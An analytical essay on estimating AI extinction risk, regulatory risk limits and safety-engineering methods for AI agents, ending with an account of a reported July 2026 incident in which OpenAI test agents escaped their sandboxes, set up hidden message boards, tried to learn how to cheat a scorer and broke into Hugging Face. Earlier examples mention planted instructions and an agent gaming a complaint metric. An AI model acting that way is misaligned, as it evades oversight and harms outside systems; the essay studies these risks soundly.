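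Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, shows in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* how much the estimate depends on what AI is compared to. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, so comparing AI to them suggests a risk near 0%. Comparing it to a more intelligent human species suggests a risk near 100%, because by his count such a species has arisen about a dozen times and its predecessor died out.

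Counting deaths from today's AI would not help either, because the worry is about systems that do not exist yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects such a count to give a very low probability of extinction, but only for today's technology.

Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, because size and frequency are related in a regular way. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has similar theory or data for AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a correct estimate would not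 help predict whether people would lose control of it.

The remaining option is to rely on judgement, and we might trust forecasters who cannot explain a number if they have often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, we would not prepare for an alien landing just because someone with an excellent record on elections predicted one within a year.

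They also argue that a track record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 1% floor affects only about one question in a hundred, and the penalty on those questions is small compared with the random variation in scores. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

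Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If the second forecaster answered 300 questions about independent rare events, gave 1% each time, and none happened, the rule of three would suggest that 1% was too high. Testers can therefore detect exaggeration if they ask about enough rare events. But the result would carry over to extinction from AI only if the events resembled it closely enough, which is the same problem as with past cases.

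AIRO tries to get around this by also asking about smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, because people will be able to check those forecasts. Its forecasters are reasonably good. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems have probably matched skilled humans on a standard set of forecasting questions. If AIRO's forecasts of small disasters prove accurate, that will be some reason to trust its forecasts of medium-sized ones. It will be a much weaker reason to trust a figure for extinction, unless the largest disasters come about in the same way as the small ones, as with asteroids.

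Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Forecasters have little new evidence to correct them, so they may keep the opinions they started with, and few changed their minds during the tournament. The same point could apply to people who have built careers on doubting AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low. They argue that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the estimate used to support the restriction.

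*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stated probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to ask for forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. It justifies asking for extinction probabilities only if people who predict progress well are also good at predicting its consequences.

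### A test of forecasters on AI progress

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
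| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

In recent forecasts of AI progress, superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's side argument that anyone who does give weight to the tournament should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3%, because trained forecasters usually beat specialists.

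The misses are not independent, however. Todd attributes many of his to a single mistake, doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. Anyone who shared that doubt would have forecast too low on many questions at once, so a long list of errors may amount to only one or two tests of judgement.

The results also do not show that the extinction estimates were too low. A forecast of extinction multiplies the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI by the chance that such an AI would kill everyone. Suppose a forecaster puts these at 20% and 2%, for a total of 0.4%. If recent progress raises the first number to 90%, the total rises to 1.8%. That is still far below 10%, because better mathematics scores are almost no evidence about the second number. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the second number is also where the tournament's forecasters relied most on speculation.

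Todd's own results show how loosely capabilities and consequences can be connected. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even though it became much more capable than they expected.

### What to do without a good estimate

Someone might conclude that the risk is small enough to ignore because nobody can justify a number for it. Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that we should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee the results of such a radical technology. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and that wouldn't reassure them.

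His own rule for complete ignorance, to assign a probability of 50%, does not work much better. AI might kill everyone, take control but leave people alive, or do neither. We could claim complete ignorance about each of these, but they cannot all have a 50% chance. The starship example does show that a missing estimate is different from a low one.

The philosopher Huw Price makes a related argument about the burden of proof in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating it needlessly, so he thinks the burden falls on whoever wants to dismiss the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict AI. These views are partly compatible, because taking a risk seriously can mean anything from funding research to banning a technology. Price's argument is strong enough to justify the research, but a ban would also do harm, which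 still counts when the danger is uncertain.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader objected that this confidence seems inconsistent with their argument, and that a government should also check whether its policies would be good enough if the risk were high. The objection is fair, because testing a policy only against low probabilities when the true probability is unknown amounts to assuming a low one.

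In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say they believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with today's level of understanding. On this view, it is misleading to treat extinction as a tail risk, and superintelligence would exceed any plausible limit on acceptable risk by a huge margin. The three work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves.

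Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to this claim too, because "most likely" is also a judgement of probability made without past cases or a tested theory. But Collman and his colleagues put the burden of evidence on the developers. If a company continues because it thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, it should publish its estimate and reasoning, even if the number is a guess, so that others can challenge them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence.

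An essay in the Breakthrough Journal from November 2026 objects to extinction as the standard. Its example is a 2025 RAND study that did not count nuclear war as an extinction risk because there are too few warheads to kill everybody, although a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions. The essay argues that far-fetched scenarios have drawn attention away from plausible catastrophes, especially those in which people use AI to do harm. According to the essay, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

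The point about standards is sound, since no sensible limit would allow a disaster just because some people survived it. It is less clear that one worry crowds out the other. Containing AI agents, securing laboratories and reporting incidents would help against both misuse and loss of control. The two worries would compete more if a government had to divide a fixed research budget between them.

### How Timothy Gowers changed his mind

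The British mathematician Timothy Gowers recently went through many of these arguments publicly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He admits that he had avoided the subject because he feared what he would have to do if he became convinced. In September 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high enough that he wanted more people to find out.

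He once argued that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill us. He now thinks that this and his other early objections were the first that come to mind and already have well-known answers. The Breakthrough Journal essay is sceptical and questions whether AI has motives, but it suggests one such answer. It describes agents that learned to cheat and break into computers because training had rewarded them for it. Such an agent could do serious damage whether or not it wants anything.

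Gowers is too uncertain to tell readers how large the risk is. He asks those who dismiss it to check that they can answer the standard replies. To show the stakes, he notes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

That calculation doesn't require an estimate of p(doom), but it does require another number that is just as hard to estimate. Nobody knows whether a group of mathematicians could reduce the risk by one in a thousand or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected saving is eight lives. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when the stakes are this high, multiplying them by almost any probability seems to justify drastic action. This problem is less serious for Gowers, who is deciding how to spend his own time, than it would be for a government deciding what other people may build.

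### Comparing the estimates with nuclear limits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that regulators should hold AI developers to a limit on risk, as they do with nuclear power. The comparison is easy to work out for individuals, because an extinction kills everyone. A person's yearly risk of dying from AI must be at least as high as the yearly risk of extinction. If we spread three of the estimates evenly over their periods, they compare with the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year as follows:

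| Estimate of extinction | Average risk to each person per year | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 100 | Over 100 times as high |
| Tournament AI experts, 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times as high |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | About half |

Even the superforecasters' figure is about fifty times the 1 in a million risk that British regulators call broadly acceptable. A comment on Hanania's article similarly argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response.

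The comparison is rough, since the British limits apply to one plant and these estimates cover all AI. A bigger weakness is that the forecasters' estimates extend past both limits. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero, which might put AI in the acceptable range. Engineers' estimates of reactor risk also differ by factors of ten or a hundred, but engineers can at least argue about particular valves and pumps. An AI regulator that adopted a nuclear-style limit would still need a way to estimate the actual risk.

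### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

A limit can still be useful if it helps to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A regulator or company starts from the acceptable risk, models how an AI could cause the harm, and works out how capable the AI could be before the risk exceeded the limit.

Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful mass-casualty attack. If analysts expect five serious attempts a year, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about 1 in 5,000. Testers then look for the level of skill at which a model would give more help than that, and safeguards must be in place before a model reaches it. But if there could be anywhere from one to fifty attempts a year, the allowed increase per attempt ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. The passing mark is therefore as uncertain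 as the risk model, even if the test itself is precise.

The exercise is still useful because it expresses different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets a threshold for each danger separately might unknowingly tolerate a thousand times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

Whoever sets a risk limit also has to say what it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers at a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The stated limit more than tripled, but the total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million. If a limit applied to each danger separately, an AI developer could make it meaningless by dividing one danger into many smaller ones, each just below the limit.

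A limit on added risk also needs a baseline. If each company compares its model with a world in which competitors have already released similar ones, each can claim to add almost no risk. All of them could then behave recklessly while staying within the limit.

Koessler and colleagues found that limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across countries and industries, so there is no single figure to copy. Price suggests 1 in 10 million as a crude upper limit for AI that threatens the species, based on the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. But a flight carries a few hundred people at most, and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion comes to 800 expected deaths. If we held AI to the same number of expected deaths as a flight, its limit would have to be far lower.

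### A common threshold for cyberattacks

A common threshold would at least stop companies from applying different rules to similar models. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed one for cyberattacks. They wanted to translate the companies' varied wording into expected harm, but the lowest threshold they recommend is a capability. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed amount of computing.

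The proposed rule might help because it would have covered two models from April 2026 that their developers' own policies treated differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI judged that the model had reached OpenAI's threshold and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered nothing under that policy.

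Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a statistical range for the success rate to be above zero, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with their formula, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the conclusion could still depend on one run. Requiring a minimum rate or a minimum number of successes would fix this.

They also estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cyber losses. To bring this below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Since many of the inputs are illustrative guesses, they sensibly say their threshold should stand even if the dollar figures change. That makes the threshold more robust, but it also means that meeting it does not establish how much risk remains.

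### What the laws say

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all deal with catastrophic or systemic risks from advanced models, but none sets a maximum probability for those risks.

The two American laws cover risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian law and the European code, applies this threshold to "foreseeable and material" risks from a single incident. It gives no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so one reader might include a 1 in 1,000 chance and another might not.

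This definition sets the threshold for harm far below extinction, in line with the Breakthrough Journal's argument. But it counts only single incidents, so it leaves out harm that accumulates across many smaller ones. Anterola and colleagues attribute most of their $68 billion to common scams and simple malicious software, and almost none of those attacks would come near $1 billion on its own.

The European rules mainly define procedures. The code calls for developers to set and explain their own criteria for accepting systemic risk. The AI Act, the law behind the code, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For AI in high-risk uses, it requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify how small that risk must be.

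OpenAI's framework shows what a developer can do under such rules. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the limits it publishes are tiers of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier, and assumes the model has if it cannot rule that out. It then decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records its reasons and the conditions that would invalidate them.

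Writing down those conditions in advance is good practice, but an outsider still cannot tell from the framework what probability of 50 deaths OpenAI would accept. Collman and colleagues made the same complaint about five companies' frameworks from 2025 and earlier. SB 53 does little to change this because, according to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework. A lax framework is therefore easier to comply with than a strict one.

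### Accepting a risk for other people

A developer that accepts a residual risk of catastrophe accepts most of it on behalf of people outside the company. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared this with the situation of bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. She also suspects that some technology executives overestimate how well their money and bunkers would protect them.

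Drivers also impose risk on others, but most people endangered by traffic benefit from it and can vote on speed limits, and insurers compensate them or their families after a crash. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill someone who has never used it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Getting people's agreement beforehand therefore matters more for AI than for cars.

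Getting individual consent from eight billion people is impossible, and requiring it would give any one person a veto. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, and suggest that regulators consult the public. A regulator can also weigh benefits to society that don't appear in a company's revenue, and has less to gain from a lenient limit than the developer does.

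Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the state needs legitimacy too, and that it cannot restrict people based on a number it cannot explain. But if a government must justify a restriction to the developers it affects, developers should also have to justify a risk to the people who bear it.

A national regulator would still answer only to its own country's voters. Koessler and colleagues point out that a model could cause harm anywhere in the world, so a limit based only on domestic deaths would leave out most of the people at risk. California's legislature, which passed SB 53, can decide what risk the state's residents should tolerate, but people in Kenya or Indonesia had no vote in electing it.

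## Designing an AI system for failures that cannot be counted

The people who build an AI system have to decide what it may do, no matter who sets the limit on risk, and they often have no probability they can trust. Gutfraind and Bier suggest borrowing from engineering, medicine and military science, where people have long protected against events whose likelihood they could not estimate. For example, engineers make a lift stronger than its expected load requires. The extra strength protects passengers from overloads that nobody thought of, without anyone having to work out how likely each one is.

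### Why the list of failures stays incomplete

The usual formula for risk multiplies the frequency of each listed event by its harm. Gutfraind and Bier think this works well when analysts can name the possible outcomes and only the probabilities are in doubt. That is true of a casino game but not of a system built on a language model, because users can type anything and developers keep connecting it to new tools. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million sequences of five steps, even without counting variations in the data passed between them.

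Attackers make the problem worse because they adapt. Once a developer blocks the most common attack, its past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks.

Gutfraind and Bier draw on *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023), in which Gutfraind collected more than 110 strategies from many fields. They sort them into five overlapping groups:

| Group | Purpose | Example for a system built on a language model |
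|---|---|---|
| Structural | Withstand surprises | Filters of several different kinds check inputs and outputs, so that one can catch what another misses |
| Reactive | Notice trouble and limit it | A monitor detects unusual behaviour and isolates the system |
| Formal | Search for hazards by a set procedure | Engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects |
| Adversarial | Counter an opponent who adapts | A decoy database, which no honest user needs, exposes an intruder |
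| Multi-stage | Improve later decisions | Developers test a series of prototypes under controlled conditions before customers get access |

Designers can narrow the choice of safeguards by considering how much harm a failure could do, what resources the project has and whether anyone is likely to attack the system. An internal reporting tool that cannot change data may need only sound basic design. A complex system that faces attackers may justify monitoring and a response team.

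The catalogue is more useful for finding ideas than for choosing between them. For example, it recommends both merging components to make a system more predictable and splitting a system into independent modules. Gutfraind and Bier have also used a language model to match strategies to projects. Its raw suggestions were usually infeasible or too complex, though some were interesting.

### What one trial found

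*Sustainability-focused Generative AI Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Shi and Gutfraind, 2025) applied the catalogue to a system that answers questions about sustainability inside a consumer electronics organisation. The system searches a curated collection of documents and writes a reply from what it finds. Of 111 strategies, the developers had already considered or adopted 34 (31%). Another 17 (15%) were new to the project and looked highly promising.

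These figures suggest that a team can get new ideas from the catalogue, but the team had not yet tried the 17 new ones, so the figures do not show whether they work. Shi and Gutfraind compare a few sample answers, graded by colour, but do not report how often the system gave wrong answers before and after adopting any strategy. In one comparison, about recycled magnets, adding curated documents helped more than adding instructions to the model.

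The count also depends on how finely the catalogue divides strategies. Demonstrations and training sessions for users appear under three separate ones. The two people who ran the trial, one of whom had compiled the catalogue, acknowledge that staff chose the strategies by judgement and that the trial covered a single organisation. They recommend combining the approach with numerical measures of how well each strategy works.

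### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who criticised both sides of the argument over "normal accidents", offers a more systematic alternative. She argues that accidents come from inadequate control over a whole system, including its people and institutions, and that broken parts are only one cause of this.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to switch off its descent engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors briefly and falsely signalled contact with the ground, and the software cut the engines 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors would do this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software did what its designers had specified, so a calculation based on the failure rates of parts would not have accounted for the accident.

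Such calculations can also be badly wrong for parts that do fail. The manufacturer of a lithium-ion aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight-hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Even a hundred aircraft flying day and night would log only about 34,000 hours in that time. If the calculation had been right, the chance of two such events in those hours would have been about 1 in 180,000.

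Leveson and Thomas go too far when they argue that failure probabilities do not suit software or people, because neither fails at random. Even if a program responds to each input in a fixed way, the inputs vary, and testers can estimate how often users will send one that causes trouble. The objection is much stronger when the trouble comes from a situation nobody included in the tests.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. He argues that training a model to score well can make dangerous outputs less likely but cannot rule them out, so designers also need limits outside the model. The person or system controlling a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and an accurate model of the process.

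Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using software to rate people's risk. The system influenced decisions even though it used illegitimate data and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. A more accurate model would have led to fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed a proper way to appeal, which no improvement to the model could provide.

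Ziosi and colleagues report that developers and researchers still apply such methods to frontier AI much less than they might.

### Analysing a database agent

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, illustrated here with an invented example. A mail-order company gives an AI agent access to a database of a million customers. The agent corrects addresses, merges duplicate records and removes old ones when support staff instruct it to.

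Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, which here include refunds going to the wrong people and private details reaching strangers. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. One hazard is a wrong record with no correct copy. The company cannot control when a customer will next ask for a refund, but it can make sure a correct copy exists.

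Next they draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Managers set rules for support staff, who instruct the agent, which sends commands to the database. The database returns results to the agent, and the agent writes a summary for the staff. The drawing already shows a weakness, because the staff learn what the agent did only from the agent's own summary.

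In the third step, the analysts go through the agent's commands and consider four ways in which each could be unsafe:

| How control goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent gives an unsafe command | It merges the records of a father and son with the same name and address |
| It does not give a command that safety requires | It leaves an old address in place after a customer moves |
| It gives a command at the wrong time | It deletes an old record before saving the new one |
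| It stops too soon or continues too long | It carries on with a mass update after the results start to look wrong |

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. Suppose the staff tell the agent that records with the same name and address are duplicates. It merges 1,204 pairs and reports the total, which is about what the supervisor expected. The son's refund then goes to his father, although the agent followed its instructions and the database worked correctly. In another scenario, the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy. In a third, a customer hides an instruction in a comment field, and the agent follows it.

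### Turning the analysis into limits

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents and turns the results into rules that a separate program could enforce. In its example, a calendar agent moves a meeting and, in an email to colleagues, reveals that the user has an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. The rules can forbid an action, require one, let the agent act freely, or make it ask a person first. The program would check each command before it runs, so safety would not depend on the agent choosing to obey.

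The mail-order company could adopt these rules:

| Rule | What it prevents or limits |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete a record, only mark it inactive | Permanent loss of a record |
| The system saves the old version before every change, in storage the agent cannot reach | Wrong edits that nobody can undo |
| A member of staff sees both full records and approves each merge | Merging two different people |
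| The agent can change at most 100 records an hour | Large-scale damage before anyone notices |
| The agent stops if the database reports more changes than staff requested | A mass update that goes wrong |

The hourly limit shows how this approach can limit damage without using probabilities. If staff inspect the changes once a day, at most 2,400 records can go wrong before somebody looks, which is less than a quarter of 1% of the database. That holds whether the cause is a programming error, an attacker or something nobody imagined, whereas a list of failures gives no such protection against the ones it leaves out.

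Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a small mathematical model of the calendar agent, using a program that searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found ways for private information to leak without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on real agents. The rules also depend on correct labels. If nobody has marked the comment field in a customer's record as private, a rule against sending out private data will not protect it.

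### Which choices still need a number

The company can decide to withhold delete permission without knowing how often the agent would misuse it. The agent can do its job without it, so withholding it has little downside. The same goes for saving old versions and keeping them out of the agent's reach.

The company does need figures to decide how long to keep those versions. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 wrong changes a year, of which 5% are discovered only after 30 days and 1% only after 90. Keeping old versions for 90 days instead of 30 would let the company restore 40 more records a year, which it can weigh against the cost of the extra storage.

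The company also has to decide which changes need approval. If the agent makes 2,000 changes a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take about 17 hours a day. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to approving them. The company would do better to require approval only for changes that are especially harmful or often wrong, and it can learn which are often wrong only by counting errors.

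The decision to use the agent at all depends partly on how its error rate compares with that of human clerks. Address errors, like ordinary car crashes, are common enough to measure, so their probability can be estimated and used in that decision.

Even the rules that need no estimate of the agent's failures can fail, because the program enforcing them could have a bug or the saved versions might not restore properly. But ordinary software is easier to test than an agent's response to every possible request. If the company tries 300 restorations and all succeed, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

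Some failures can also happen without breaking any rule. The agent may stay within its hourly limit but enter a plausible, wrong address, and the parcel may arrive at a stranger's house before anyone notices. Better checks would reduce this risk, but some will remain as long as the agent can edit addresses.

### Adapting the calculation

Other researchers would keep the probabilities but make them rougher and easier to question. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) modify the nuclear industry's method for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They accept that fault trees suit AI poorly, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates.

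Assessors using the framework go through an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting and the areas of life it might affect. For each one, they consider what harm would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm from competence as well as incompetence. For example, a database agent might merge the wrong records by mistake, or it might follow an instruction to reduce the number of unresolved complaints by marking them all as resolved.

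The assessors then break each scenario into steps and place its likelihood in one of nine bands. The highest band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Severity has six levels. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will plant an instruction in the company's database this year, a 30% chance that the agent will then obey it, and a 10% chance that private data will get out as a result. The product is 1.5%. If the 30% could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the result ranges from 1% to 3%, which still fits in a band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

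Assessors also write down their evidence, assumptions and possible biases. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. An engineer who learns that a new model obeys planted instructions more often can then find the step to correct in that record.

The headline result is the highest risk level in any scenario, so mild scenarios cannot hide a severe one. But it does not add up the risks. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1.5% chance of an incident, the chance of at least one is about 14%, enough to move the total into a higher band. The framework also produces a table of all the scenarios, which is worth checking too.

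Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to check, that a thorough assessment takes substantial resources, and that no current method fully deals with unknown dangers. Their tool was an early version that had only begun user testing. They argue that a rough estimate with stated reasons is still a better basis for a decision than simply calling a danger plausible.

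### What the experts have not solved

Jackson, Wisakanto and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model the risks of advanced AI. They want more numerical modelling, but the problems they describe affect whether anyone can use it to show that a system is probably safe.

The most serious problem is coverage, because a risk model includes only the scenarios its builders chose. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the total risk. Under probable safety, a developer needs to prove that a system stays within a risk limit, but a lower bound can only show that a system exceeds one.

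Many models also assume that their inputs are independent. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the steps of an attack tend to become easier together. Checking every pair of inputs for such links soon becomes laborious, because five inputs make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Adding detail can therefore make a model look more precise while making it depend on more guesses.

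Researchers also cannot check the models' results against past events, as insurers can with flood models, because the AI catastrophes being modeled have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. The workshop's participants suggested testing individual steps instead. For example, researchers could run a controlled trial of how much an AI helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate.

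Even a good estimate can go out of date. Participants wanted modellers to track the evidence behind every assumption and to revise their work after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI, without waiting for an annual review. They also thought an organisation that helps a developer with its models should not later audit them.

Estimates with these weaknesses are still good enough for some uses. If several models give different figures for the total risk but all show the same safeguard reducing it most, a company can install that safeguard. Jackson and colleagues also describe earlier work that recommends firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and probabilities for the rest. This is sensible for the database agent, because the company can forbid deletion outright and reserve its estimates for questions like how long to keep old versions.

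### When to stop adding safeguards

Safeguards cost money and can cause accidents. Gutfraind and Bier concede this, citing Three Mile Island. Leveson and Thomas describe another case, the crash of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Pilots slow an aircraft after landing by reversing its engines' thrust, and a safety lock prevents them from doing so in the air. The landing was so soft that the sensors did not register the aircraft's weight on its wheels, so the lock stayed on. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, increased engine power, and the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

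The database rules could conflict too. If a customer asks the company to erase her details, the saved versions will still contain them. If the agent stops halfway through a mass update, only half the records will be in the new format. Analysts can look for such conflicts by adding each safeguard to the control structure and repeating the four steps, but every repetition takes time.

How much time the analysis takes is unclear. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. However, they are promoting their own method, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls such analysis labour-intensive and examines AI tools that help with it. Those tools have their own hazards, such as emailing a safety report with unresolved errors.

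STPA does not guarantee a complete list either. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

None of these methods establishes when a company has done enough. The precautionary rule in Gutfraind and Bier's catalogue is to invest in preventing the worst outcome regardless of its probability. But someone can always imagine another terrible outcome, so the company would run out of money before it had addressed them all. Wisakanto and colleagues mention a common engineering standard under which a company stops when further reductions in risk would cost far more than they are worth. To apply it, the company needs some idea of how much risk the next safeguard would remove.

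A rough estimate of how much a safeguard reduces risk can be enough to decide whether to buy it. Suppose a safeguard costs €50,000 a year and is meant to prevent a €2 million loss. It pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of the loss by more than 2.5 percentage points. The company should buy it if estimates of the reduction range from 5 to 20 points, but not if they range from 0.01 to 0.1. The company needs a better estimate only when the range includes 2.5.

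This works for a customer database because the losses are limited. For a €1 trillion catastrophe, spending the same €50,000 would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance by 1 in 20 million, and nobody can estimate the risks of AI that finely. It is then more useful to ask whether the system needs the ability to cause such harm at all. Doshi and colleagues accept that in some high-stakes settings the answer may be to give an agent very little autonomy, or not to use one.

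## The July 2026 agent break-in: containing, reporting and slowing down

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The incident shows how a developer manages risk after prevention fails.

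There are two detailed accounts of the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that two METR staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent at OpenAI, reading messages and records of the agents' reasoning.

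### What the agents did

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 later joined the attack. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were working on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some were impossible because they contained mistakes. According to OpenAI, 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

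| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; its repairs happen to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
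| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |

### The mistake of counting agents separately

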